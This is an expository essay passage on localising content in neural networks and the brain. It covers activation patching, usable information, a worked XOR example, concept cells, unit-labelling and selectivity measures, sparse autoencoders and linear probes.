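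No later layer in a feedforward network holds more total information about the input than the first, but a later layer can be more useful. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Layer Mystery of VLA*, compared layers in models that control a robot from camera images and a written command. They froze the part of the model that processes images and text, trained a controller on each of its layers in turn, and measured how often the controller succeeded. With one model, the best layer was the 3rd on one set of tasks and the 16th on another. With a different model, it was the 31st of 36. Always using the deepest layer lowered the success rate by an average of 17.89 percentage points compared with using the best one.

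They also gave controllers several layers at once, and 47 of 54 such combinations did worse than the best single layer. In a deterministic chain, a set of layers holds no more information than its shallowest layer, so information content alone gives no reason to expect a combination to do better. Layers differ in how easily a particular downstream system can extract the information it needs.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turn this into a measure. They fix a family *V* of predictors that the reader may use and define the usable information in *X* about *Y* as

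*I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)*

Here *H_V(Y | ∅)* is the lowest average error that any predictor in *V* can reach without seeing *X*, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. *H_V(Y | X)* is the lowest average error when the predictor sees *X*. If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information is ordinary mutual information. If *V* is smaller, processing *X* can increase usable information. The data processing inequality therefore doesn't conflict with object identity becoming easier to read at later stages, but the stage where it becomes readable depends on *V*.

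### Replacing a whole stage

A set of activity is a *complete cut* if every path from the stimulus to the output passes through it. In a strict chain, every whole stage is a complete cut, so the processing after stage *k* can be written as a single function *gk*, with *Y = gk(Xk)*.

Suppose a network names actor A in one photograph and actor B in another. While the network processes B's photograph, a researcher replaces all the activity in layer *k* with the activity from A's. The later layers then compute *gk(Xk(A))*, which is the output for A's photograph. The same happens if the researcher replaces the first layer, the last layer or the pixels. It also happens in an untrained network with random weights, whatever label that network gives A. If the layers are noisy, the outputs have the same distribution as those for A's photograph.

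Whole-layer replacement is therefore useful for checking that the patching code works, but it can't show which layer holds a representation, because replacing any layer gives the same result. The same would be true of the brain if it were a strict chain. Imposing A's pattern on every neuron in the LGN would make the viewer see A, but this wouldn't show that people recognise actors in the LGN.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a similar warning about smaller patches. In a run on the original input, a component in layer *N* receives the original outputs of all earlier layers. If copying its activation into another run restores the original answer, the earlier components may still have done the important computation. They describe such an experiment as finding a cross-section of the *circuit*, the set of components responsible for the behaviour.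 A circuit can have many cross-sections, just as a river can be dammed at many points.

A patch that covers only part of a stage can fail because the rest of the stage still carries activity from the other image. Whether it succeeds depends on the network's learned weights, so the result is informative.

### Why strict necessity selects the last stage

Teller and Pugh also required that activity elsewhere in the visual system not be necessary for the percept. Whether this narrows the search depends on what "necessary" means.

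In ordinary viewing, every stage of a strict chain is necessary, because if any stage is inactive, no information about the photograph reaches the next one. On this reading, a chain with more than one stage has no bridge locus, since activity outside any proposed locus is also necessary.

A stricter reading allows artificial interventions, as Teller and Pugh's argument about the retina does. The retina is unnecessary if someone could produce the right pattern directly in the next stage. The same reasoning rules out every stage except the last, which has no later stage to take its place. Strict necessity therefore selects the last stage of any chain, however little it contributes to recognising the actor. Movshon doesn't make this argument, but it follows from the definition he quotes.

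The last stage of a feedforward network is the output layer, so applying the definition of the bridge locus to a network would only identify the layer that returns the answer. The engineer who built the network already knows which layer that is.

Teller and Pugh have a reply for the brain. Their chain ends in a percept, and the brain's activity continues beyond it to memory, speech and movement. Stimulating a person's mouth muscles to form an actor's name would not make the person see the actor. The last stage for seeing could therefore lie well before the last stage for behaviour, and finding it would be a real discovery. I think this reply works, but it depends mostly on M\*, the map from neural states to percepts, and the arrows between stages can't show where M\* applies. A network has an output but no agreed counterpart to M\*, so the reply doesn't apply to networks.

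### One small network, several locations

Take two spots of light, each on or off, and a network whose task is to report whether exactly one is on. Logicians call this function *exclusive or*, or XOR. Jurafsky and Martin work through a small network for it, which they take from a 2016 textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues. Let *a* and *b* be 1 for a lit spot and 0 for a dark one. The network has two hidden units and an output:

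*h1 = ReLU(a + b)*

*h2 = ReLU(a + b − 1)*

*y = h1 − 2·h2*

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's answer is "yes" when *y* is above 0.5.

| *a, b* | *h1* | *h2* | *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Jurafsky and Martin use the network to show why hidden layers are useful. The network can also be used to show that the answer to "where is XOR?" depends on the criterion, though that comparison and its calculations are not theirs.

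The first criterion to try is the presence of information. If the four inputs are equally likely, the input carries 2 bits. *Improving the Trainability of Deep Neural Networks through Layerwise Batch-Entropy Regularization* (2022) explains that in a deterministic network, a layer's information about the input equals the layer's own entropy. The hidden layer has three patterns, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so it carries 1.5 bits. The output carries 1 bit. The hidden layer does not distinguish between the two ways of lighting a single spot, and the output also does not distinguish between no lit spots and two. The answer to the XOR question is 1 bit, and all of it is present at every stage.

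A linear readout, however, is more accurate from *h1* and *h2* than from the input. A linear classifier on the input outputs "yes" when *w1·a + w2·b + c* is above zero. To get the two "yes" cases right, it needs *w1 + c > 0* and *w2 + c > 0*, which together imply *w1 + w2 + 2c > 0*. To get the two "no" cases right, it needs *c ≤ 0* and *w1 + w2 + c ≤ 0*, which together imply *w1 + w2 + 2c ≤ 0*. No values of *w1*, *w2* and *c* satisfy both conditions, so the classifier gets at most three of the four cases right, or 75%. It can reach this by outputting "yes" whenever at least one spot is lit. The weighted sum *h1 − 2·h2* gets all four right.

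The measure of usable information that Xu and colleagues define quantifies this contrast. Here the permitted predictors are logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum into a probability. The best logistic regression on the raw input gives every case a probability of one half, so the usable information about XOR is 0 bits. A logistic regression on the hidden layer comes as close to certainty as we like if its weights are large enough, so the usable information there is 1 bit. The ordinary information about XOR is 1 bit in both the input and the hidden layer.

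The value of hidden unit *h1* determines the answer, since 1 means "yes" and 0 or 2 means "no". But no single threshold on *h1* separates the two answers, because "yes" lies between the two "no" values. The value of hidden unit *h2* doesn't determine the answer, since it is zero both when no spot is lit and when one is. Anyone who knows *h1* can calculate *h2* from it, so *h2* adds no information. But the two units together make XOR linearly readable, which it isn't from either unit alone. In this sense, XOR is distributed within the hidden stage.

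Removing units suggests yet another location. With *h2* set to zero, the network wrongly answers "yes" when both spots are lit, and 75% of its answers are correct. With *h1* set to zero, it always answers "no" and is correct 50% of the time, so by this test *h1* matters more. But the network gets 75% right if *h1* is held at its average value of 1 instead of zero, so the damage depends partly on what replaces the missing activity.

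Copying the whole hidden layer from one run to another necessarily transfers the answer. Copying one unit does so only for some pairs of inputs. Suppose the original run has one spot lit and its answer is "yes". Copying its *h1* into a run with no lit spots changes that run's answer to "yes", while copying *h2* has no effect. If the second run has both spots lit, copying *h2* changes the answer and copying *h1* does not. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching traces the difference between two particular inputs, and here the unit it identifies depends on the second input.

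The criteria disagree even about a network with three ReLUs' worth of arithmetic or less:

| Criterion | Where XOR meets it |
|---|---|
| The activity determines the answer | Every whole stage, and *h1* alone |
| A linear classifier can recover the answer | *h1* and *h2* together, and *y* |
| Setting the hidden unit to zero does the most damage | *h1* |
| Copying the activity always transfers the answer | Every whole stage, but neither hidden unit alone |
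| Activity elsewhere is unnecessary, in the strict sense | *y* |

These results are all certain and consistent with one another. We know every weight in the network and every state it can be in. A researcher who still asks where XOR "really" is would have to specify which of these facts the question is about.

### Connections that skip a stage

XOR also has a solution with a single hidden unit. Removing *h1* and connecting the two inputs directly to the output gives *y = a + b − 2·h2*, which produces the same outputs as before. The hidden layer now consists only of *h2* and is no longer a complete cut.

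Both earlier results about whole stages fail if we apply them to *h2*. When *h2* is 1, the answer is certainly "no". When it is 0, which happens in three cases out of four, about 0.92 bits of uncertainty about the answer remain. The hidden layer therefore holds only about 0.31 bits of information about XOR, while the output holds 1 bit. The rest reaches the output through the direct connections, so no information is created along the way. Copying the hidden layer also no longer reliably transfers the answer. If we copy *h2* from a run with one lit spot into a run with none, it stays at 0 and so does the output.

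The argument holds again if the cut includes the direct connections. The inequality then applies to *a*, *b* and *h2* together, and copying all three always transfers the answer. Some connections in the cortex also skip levels, so a single area may not be a complete cut, even if we ignore feedback.

Transformers have a connection of this kind around every attention and MLP step, since each step only adds its result to the residual stream. *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models* (2024) lists the residual stream, the attention output, a single attention head and the MLP output as places where a researcher can patch. Of these, only the residual stream includes the information that bypasses the block. The residual streams of all the tokens after a given block therefore form a complete cut, and they form a strict chain from one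 block to the next. The attention outputs or MLP outputs of a block do not, even when taken for all tokens.

### Many tokens at one depth

Patching one token of a transformer leaves activity from the second image in the other tokens, so the researcher can't know in advance whether the output will reflect the patch.

Two experiments on language models illustrate this. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) describes a model that chose among options, each with a name and a description. The researchers swapped the names, then copied the name tokens' states from the original run into the swapped run. A score of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original preference for the correct description. The patch scored 0.93 at layer 12, 0.90 at layer 15, 0.56 at layer 16, 0.17 at layer 20 and about zero at layer 24. By layer 24, whatever the names contributed had moved to other tokens. Patching the option markers,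 names and descriptions together scored at least 0.86 at every layer. Because that patch was close to a complete cut, its consistently high scores provide little evidence about where the choice took place, and the decline for the names alone is much more informative.

In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), researchers instructed a model to avoid a word, then patched the residual stream at one token position with its value from a run without the instruction. In layers 0 to 17, this changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, since later layers could still read the instruction from other positions. When the model had obeyed the instruction, patching raised the word's probability by 0.24 at layer 26 and 0.38 at layer 27. Patching only the attention output never changed the probability by more than 0.10. The effect of patching a position therefore depends greatly on whether the patch includes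 the skip connection.

If a vision transformer computes its output only from the CLS token, that token is a complete cut after the final block. It alone determines the output, so replacing it with the CLS token from another image must transfer that image's answer. A large effect from patching the CLS token in the final block therefore follows from the architecture, but the same effect several blocks earlier might be a discovery. Murphy's model averages the patch tokens, so no single token ever has this role.

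The data processing inequality also applies to the complete set of tokens, not to each token separately. The CLS token starts as the same vector for every image, so it holds no information about the picture until attention brings in content from the patches. How much it gains has to be measured. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, made images of 18 coloured shapes and measured how much information a vision transformer's final layer holds about which colours go with which shapes. A deep-network probe recovered 48.5% of this information from the CLS token, and a linear probe recovered only 14.3%. A probe that could attend to all the patch tokens recovered 92.2%. Someone who tested only the CLS token would wrongly conclude that the final layer had lost over half of the information, when most of it was in the patch tokens.

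### Loops

If area A sends signals to area B and B sends signals back, A comes both before and after B. The system therefore has no last stage that a criterion of strict necessity could pick out.

We can recover a chain by following the whole system through time, because its complete state at one moment, together with any new input and noise, determines its state at the next. But a complete cut must then include every area at a single moment. Overwriting A alone doesn't determine the output, because B still holds activity from the old image and sends some of it back a step later. If the photograph stays in view, the cut must also include the light still arriving at the eye.

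For the same reason, an area in a loop can gain information about the photograph after its first response. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, which applies to the whole system, not to one area at two different times. If feedback in the brain adds such information to V1, the question "how much does V1 represent?" is incomplete unless it specifies a time.

Following the system through time also allows the strict definition to pick something out again, but now it picks out activity at a particular moment rather than an area alone. The last activity before a percept might be in the temporal lobe, or in V1 if a returning signal completes the process there. A theory of the bridge locus would then have to specify both an area and a moment, and the same area could be an early stage for one part of the process and the final stage for another.

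## Evidence from single neurons and single network units

Physiologists can tie a visual content to a particular cell in a particular area by recording from one neuron at a time. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel used this method to find neurons in the cat's visual cortex that fired when a bar of light appeared at a certain position and angle. The physiologist Horace Barlow proposed five "dogmas" in *Single Units and Sensation* (1972) as a general theory of how such neurons relate to perception.

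He held that understanding the nervous system requires studying interactions between cells, not anything larger or smaller. In his view, the sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as it can with as few active neurons as possible. Each neuron has a trigger feature, the pattern that makes it fire, and both development and experience match these features to patterns that recur in the world. A percept corresponds to activity in a small number of high-level neurons, each representing something about as complex as what a word might denote. Faster firing in these neurons corresponds to greater certainty that the trigger feature is present.

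Barlow's claim about percepts is a linking proposition in Teller's sense. It places the immediate basis of a percept late in the chain of stages, but it does not require a separate cell for every percept. A few cells could together represent an elderly woman with white hair and glasses, much as a few words could describe her, and each cell would also help to represent other people.

The *grandmother cell* is a more extreme idea: a neuron that fires when a person sees or thinks of their grandmother and at no other time. It began as a joke in the lectures of the neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. If such cells existed for everything a person can recognise, the units that carry a content would simply be the cells that fire only for it.

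### Concept cells in the human brain

The best-known candidates come from the medial temporal lobe, on the inner side of the temporal lobe. It receives input from IT and includes the hippocampus, which is important for memory. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from this region in eight people with epilepsy. Doctors had implanted the electrodes to find where the seizures began, and chose their positions on clinical grounds alone.

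In a screening session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects. The researchers noted which pictures made at least one unit respond, then showed three to eight different pictures of the same people or things in a later session. Each picture appeared six times for one second, and the patient pressed a key to report whether it contained a face.

The later sessions yielded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were small groups of neurons whose signals the equipment could not separate. By a strict criterion, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and these responded to an average of only 2.8% of the pictures.

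To test whether a unit responded to a person and not just to one photograph, Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated it as a detector. For every possible firing threshold, they compared the share of that person's pictures that drove the unit above the threshold with the share of other pictures that did. Plotting one share against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0.5 for one that performs at chance. They called a unit invariant if its area was larger than the areas for 99 random sets of pictures. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 were invariant, with a median area of 0.94. Thirty-eight of these responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to foods.

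One unit in the hippocampus fired in response to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but little or not at all to the 80 other pictures, including some of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in a Catwoman costume and her written name. A third patient mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House, and a unit in this patient responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera". The unit's activity therefore matched what the patient took the building to be.

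Quian Quiroga and colleagues nevertheless deny that each of these neurons codes for only one percept. Eight of the 51 invariant units responded to two different people, or to a person and an object. The sessions were also too short to test more than a tiny fraction of the things a patient could recognise. Finally, the researchers found effective pictures more often than they would expect to if each unit responded to only one thing. Suppose that a patient can recognise 10,000 things and that each unit responds to exactly one of them. Showing 94 things to 47 units, the average number per session, would then produce fewer than one match every two sessions. The actual sessions yielded more than two invariant units each. The researchers chose pictures that the patients were likely to know, so this calculation is only a rough guide, but it suggests that each unit responds to many things outside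 the test set. Researchers now usually call these neurons *concept cells*, a name that doesn't imply one cell per concept.

Roy (2012), in *A theory of the brain*, argues that a neuron can respond to several things and still have a meaning of its own. He contrasts distributed representations, in which each neuron helps represent several concepts, with *localist* ones, in which an observer can interpret each neuron without knowing what the others are doing. He gives the example of a 1981 model of reading with separate units for parts of letters, letters and words. The unit for the letter K is active for many words but still means "K". Similarly, a neuron that fired to both the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower might represent towers.

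In *An extension of the localist representation theory*, Roy argues that the brain makes wide use of grandmother cells. One of his examples is a hippocampal neuron that fired in response to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. It also fired, more weakly, in response to Whoopi Goldberg. Roy is right that counting the pictures that activate a neuron can't establish what it represents. But his standard for assigning a meaning is easy to meet, because an observer can find some common theme in almost any short list of pictures. Checking whether the label is correct would require testing the neuron with new pictures that fit the theme and others that nearly fit it.

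Even a perfect Aniston cell would not be the place where the percept of Aniston forms. Quian Quiroga and colleagues point out that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive images, and they link the cells to turning percepts into memories. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* (Rey, Gori and colleagues, 2020) contrasts these cells with neurons in IT, whose graded responses distinguish one picture from another. Rey and colleagues argue that medial temporal neurons tend not to represent sensory details, so a full memory of someone's face also needs the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that includes IT.

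A search for selective neurons can also miss content that is present, as it would have missed face familiarity in the midfusiform recordings described earlier.

### How a network unit gets its label

Researchers can test a network's units on far more pictures than any patient could look at. The simplest method is to run a large collection of images through the network and inspect the ones that activate a unit most strongly. If those images all show dogs, the researcher calls the unit a dog unit. But the collection may not include the unit's preferred image, and the dog photographs may also share grass, fur or a camera angle that the unit is responding to instead.

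The alternative is to synthesise an image for the unit. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, define the goal as finding

*x\* = arg max f(x)*

where *f(x)* is the unit's activation for image *x*. The procedure starts from a random image and repeatedly changes it in whichever direction raises the activation fastest:

*x ← x + η ∂f/∂x*

The number *η* sets the size of each step, and the network's weights don't change. Adjusting pixels directly tends to produce noise that activates the unit but looks meaningless to people. Zhu and Cangelosi therefore adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead, for 1,000 steps, and slightly shift and rotate the image along the way.

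For MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the optimised images showed edges and fine textures for early layers, honeycombs and grids for middle layers, and fur-like and eye-like patterns for late layers. For a vision transformer, each image was optimised using a channel's combined activity over all tokens, so it can describe a channel in a given block but can't show which token carries the content.

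Both methods rely on a person to name what the pictures have in common. Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, instead compares each unit with images in which people have marked the regions that contain particular objects, parts, textures and colours. For unit *k*, the method first sets a threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all image positions. It then scores the overlap with concept *c*:

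*IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|*

*M(x)* is the region of image *x* where unit *k*'s activation exceeds its threshold, and *L(x)* is the region that people marked as concept *c*. The sums run over images. The score, called "intersection over union", is 1 if the two sets of regions are identical and 0 if they never overlap. Bau and colleagues labelled a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04.

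That cut-off is low. If the active and marked regions are equal in total area, a score of 0.04 means that about 92% of the active area lies outside the concept. The measure also gives large concepts low scores. If the score is computed on the same images used to set the activation threshold, a concept that fills a fifth of the image area can't score above 0.005/0.2 = 0.025, even if the unit is active only within that concept. A label from Network Dissection is therefore evidence of a spatial association, and the score is more informative than the label.

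### Curve detectors and multimodal units

Two discoveries made around 2020 persuaded many researchers that individual network units were worth studying. In one of them, Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues described a family of ten curve detectors in one layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Each unit responded most strongly to curves at a particular angle. When the researchers rotated a drawn curve, one unit's activity fell as the next one's rose. Each detector has a clear label, but the representation of a curve's exact angle is distributed across several detectors in the layer through their relative activity.

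In 2021 Gabriel Goh and colleagues reported *multimodal neurons* in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. One late unit in a convolutional version of CLIP responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Goh and colleagues compared such units to the Halle Berry neuron, which also responded to both pictures and text. They also showed that CLIP could mistake an apple with a paper label reading "iPod" for an iPod. This mistake shows that written words can affect the model's output, but not that any one multimodal unit causes the effect.

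Both cases fit the view that simple features appear early in a network and abstract ones late. But the researchers chose these units because they were easy to interpret, so they may not be typical of their layers.

### Why selectivity measures disagree

Ella Gale, Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of selectivity on the same units of AlexNet. The measures often disagreed, and two popular ones gave misleadingly high scores. One of these, *precision*, is the share of a unit's strongest-activating images that belong to a single class. The other compares the unit's mean activation for its preferred class, *μ1*, with its mean activation for everything else, *μ2*:

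*(μ1 − μ2) / (μ1 + μ2)*

A hypothetical unit shows how both measures can mislead. Suppose 50 of 50,000 test images show monarch butterflies. The unit's activation is 10 for ten of the butterfly images and 1 for the other forty. It is 1 for a fifth of the remaining images and 0 for the rest. The ten images that activate the unit most strongly all show butterflies, so precision over those ten is 100%. The mean activation is 2.8 for butterfly images and 0.2 for the others. The difference between these means divided by their sum is 2.6/3, or about 0.87 out of a possible 1.

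However, the unit is a poor butterfly detector. With a threshold between 1 and 10, it misses 80% of the butterflies. With a threshold between 0 and 1, it responds to all of them but also to 9,990 other images, so only about 0.5% of the images that activate it show butterflies. Gale and colleagues found that the most selective hidden units in real networks also missed many examples of their class, responded to many images of other things, or both. They concluded that the networks had not learned object detectors in their hidden layers.

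The test that Quian Quiroga and colleagues used counts both misses and false alarms, and the Aniston neuron passed it perfectly. But they could test the neuron on only 80 other pictures. A neuron that responded to 1% of unrelated pictures would have about a 45% chance of responding to none of those 80. Human neurons may therefore look more selective than network units partly because experimenters can't test them on as many pictures.

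Synthesised images do not resolve the disagreement. Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a unit responds normally to natural photographs, while the standard optimisation procedure produces an image the designers chose. This is possible because a circuit can distinguish synthesised images from photographs and process them differently. Ordinary networks contain no such deliberate trick, but Geirhos and colleagues found that they also process synthesised images very differently from natural ones. A synthesised image proves that the unit responds to that image, but researchers need a separate test to learn whether it responds to similar things in photographs.

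### More features than units

Some units, called *polysemantic*, respond strongly to things with no obvious connection. For example, a well-known unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction in activation space (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*).

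Imagine a stage with two units and three features, "wheel", "eye" and "leaf". Each feature adds a pattern of activity to the two units:

| Feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Eye | −1 | 0 |
| Leaf | 0.5 | −0.87 |

Unit 1 has the same positive activity for wheels and leaves, so the images that activate it most would be a puzzling mixture of the two. A readout can multiply each unit's activity by its value in the wheel pattern and add the results. This gives 1 when only a wheel is present and −0.5 when only an eye or only a leaf is, so a threshold at zero detects the wheel correctly. If a wheel and a leaf appear together, however, each reads out at only half strength. Superposition therefore works best when few features are present at once.

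If this explanation is right, a unit's label can be wrong even when the stage has a clean representation, but all three features are still represented at the same stage.

To recover the directions, researchers train a *sparse autoencoder* on a stage's activity *x*. In a common version, its two steps are

*z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)*

*x̂ = Dz + b*

The matrix *E* turns the activity into a longer list of feature activations, *z*, and *D* turns that list back into an estimate of the original activity, *x̂*. The vectors *b* and *c* are learned offsets. Training makes *x̂* as close as possible to *x* while allowing only a few entries of *z* to be active. Each column of *D* is a direction in the space of the original units, and researchers label these directions as they once labelled units. The same feature can be a single entry in *z* and a pattern over hundreds of units in *x*, so whether a code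 counts as local depends partly on the coordinates researchers use to describe it.

### Features within one layer

Learned directions can match human categories better than the original units do. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) tests this in DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta trained without labels, by scoring how well each feature captures a general category that includes several narrower ones. Across all layers, none of the model's 61,440 original units scored above 0.99. Of 491,520 features learned by sparse autoencoders, 479 did, compared with 6 of the same number of random directions. This is strong evidence that sparse autoencoders find structure that isn't visible in single units. Only about one feature in a thousand scored this high, but a feature could score lower and still represent something narrow or visual, such as a texture.

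Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of sparse autoencoder on three vision models, DINOv2, a standard ViT and SigLIP, using three image collections. The autoencoders accounted for 89% to 99% of the variance in the models' activity, but their features were often hard to interpret, which is another reason for caution.

To measure this, Chiaburu and colleagues divided images into a grid and had one model describe each part in words. A language model then used these descriptions to propose a label for a feature, and used the label to predict where the feature would be active in other images. The feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the combination. Shuffling the descriptions in one test reduced the average score to about zero.

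Scores from human volunteers correlated with the language model's scores at 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87), but the comparison used only 14 images. A different measure, based on whether a feature's images resemble one another, did not correlate with the language model's scores. Low scores may also partly reflect poor descriptions, since translating an image into words loses visual detail. The disagreement about how to measure the selectivity of units therefore also applies to the features meant to replace them.

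### Features that recur across layers

Training a separate autoencoder at each stage can show whether the same feature occurs at more than one stage. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) did this for the CLS token of a small 12-layer vision transformer, at many points in its training. They expanded the token's 192 values into 960 features and considered two features similar if the same images tended to activate both. They also applied each autoencoder to the activity of other layers, and used whichever comparison gave the higher similarity.

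For each feature, they turned the similarities into a distribution over layers and calculated its localisation,

*λ = 1 − H/log 12*

where *H* is the distribution's entropy. A feature confined to one layer has a *λ* of 1, and a feature equally present in all 12 has a *λ* of 0. They called a feature "spread" if its average *λ* was below 0.5. A feature present equally in three layers scores 0.56 and one present equally in four scores 0.44, so "spread" means roughly four layers or more.

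Järve and colleagues found such spread features throughout training, but mainly near its start and in the earlier layers. Features from deeper layers settled sooner. Other features migrated, meaning that the layer where they were easiest to detect changed during training. At most about 4% of the features from any layer at any point in training moved to deeper layers. Moves to earlier layers were more common and, where they were strongest, averaged about 2.5 layers.

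The layer that best reveals a feature can therefore change during training, even though the architecture stays the same. These results come from a single small architecture, and features with similar activation patterns aren't necessarily identical. A feature may also recur across layers because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. If one layer computes a feature and the next five leave it unchanged, it may be readable in all six.

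Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026), in *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, come closer to separating these possibilities. A *transcoder* resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the output of an MLP from the MLP's input. Their version predicts the output at layer *j* from the sparse features of that layer and all earlier ones:

*ŷj = c1 + c2 + … + cj*

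Here *ci* is the contribution from layer *i*. Its share of the credit is *(ci · ŷj) / (ŷj · ŷj)*, and these shares add up to 1. A share can be negative if a layer's contribution opposes the total.

In 12-layer CLIP models, a layer's MLP output was attributed mostly to that layer's own features for patch tokens, but to features across many earlier layers for the CLS token. The final representation still depended mostly on a few layers. Keeping only the four highest-scoring layers was enough to recover the original model's accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring one reduced it substantially. But because features from different layers overlap, another transcoder might predict the same output and attribute it to the layers in different proportions.

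*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which pairs vision models with language models, reports a cruder count, the average number of features that were most active for an image across layers. It was about 5 with CLIP, 8 with the vision model I-JEPA and 9 with DINOv2. A low count could mean that the same few features recur across layers, or that the model represents fewer things in the image.

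A content can also depend on several stages because each builds part of it. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, studied how CLIP and DINO models process icons for abstract ideas such as "angry", which an icon might convey with a face, flames and the colour pink. They collected 269,610 icons for 1,355 concepts and trained a transcoder at each layer. To estimate how much feature *s* contributes to a later feature *t*, they multiplied the activation of *s* by the rate at which *t* changes with it:

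*A(s → t) = a(s) × ∂a(t)/∂a(s)*

Tracing these contributions back from the output showed mostly colours and simple shapes in early layers, then object-like features such as faces or fire, and then the abstract concept. Icons that spelled out the word followed a different route, through text-related features. As with mirror-image tuning, much of the computation happens before the layer where the result appears.

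The labels in this sequence are less certain than the sequence. Ding and colleagues labelled each feature with concepts whose presence correlated with its activity over many icons, but removed any concept absent from the icon being explained. A feature that responds to both red things and circles is labelled only "red" when the icon contains no circle. This makes the explanation of one image easier to read, but can make a polysemantic feature seem to have a single meaning.

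### Selectivity and use

If a neuron or network unit responds selectively to something, information about that thing is present at that stage of processing, and a simple decoder could recover it. Roy describes an experiment by Cerf and colleagues (2010) in which a computer served as the decoder. In each patient, the researchers found four medial temporal neurons that responded to four different pictures. They then superimposed two of the pictures and asked the patient to think about one of them. The computer made each picture more or less visible according to the neurons' firing rates. Patients made the picture they were asked to think about fully visible in 596 of 864 trials.

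Roy concludes that each neuron has a meaning of its own, since the computer could use its firing to identify which picture the patient was thinking about. But the researchers had programmed the computer to connect that neuron with that picture. In Edwards's terms, the experiment created a new consumer for the signal and did not examine the existing consumers, which are the cells that receive it inside the brain.

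The same gap exists in networks. Suppose a unit is active for every dog and for nothing else, but all its outgoing weights are zero. It would get a perfect score on every measure of selectivity but have no effect on the network's answer. The hidden unit *h2* in the XOR network is a poor detector of the answer, yet the network can't compute XOR without it. Even the most selective unit is therefore only a candidate for experiments that delete it, or that record from it while the percept changes and the image does not.

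## Evidence from decoding information at successive stages

Visual information can be distributed across so many units in a stage that no single unit is selective for it. Researchers can look for this information by training a classifier on the activity of each whole stage and plotting accuracy against depth. Many then conclude that the network or brain represents the information at the stage with the highest accuracy.

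### How a linear probe works

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave these classifiers the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. To probe layer *k*, a researcher freezes the trained network, runs labelled images through it and stores the layer's activity, *hk*, for each image. The probe turns that activity into a probability for every class:

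*p = softmax(W·hk + b)*

The matrix *W* has a weight for every pair of unit and class, *b* has an offset for every class, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores into probabilities. Training changes only *W* and *b*. The researcher then measures the probe's error on new images and trains a new probe on the next layer. The fitting can't get stuck in a poor local minimum, so a high error is not just the result of an unlucky training run.

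Linear probes measure how easily a linear classifier can use the information in a representation. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the same file in hexadecimal digits. The printout contains at least as much information, but the photograph is easier to use when deciding whether to run.

In ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the raw image, 94% after the first of 16 blocks and 31% after the last. It rose only once along the way, from 76% to 77%. Early layers contain too many numbers for a practical probe, so Alain and Bengio pooled each channel over all positions into one number. This gave the probe 256 numbers after the first block and 2,048 after the last, which may account for part of the improvement. But the error also fell from 77% to 51% over six consecutive blocks with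 1,024 channels each, so the growing number of channels can't explain all of it.

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers of a small handwritten-digit network with random weights, mostly at the first ReLU. Random nonlinear combinations of pixels are easier to classify than the pixels themselves. Later studies therefore often probe an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

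### Pattern decoding and untangling

Neuroscientists call the same procedure pattern decoding. They record many neurons while an animal looks at pictures, train a classifier on some of the trials, and test it on the rest. In people, they mostly use functional MRI. Each fMRI measurement combines the activity of a great many neurons, so a successful decoder can't show which neurons carry the pattern.

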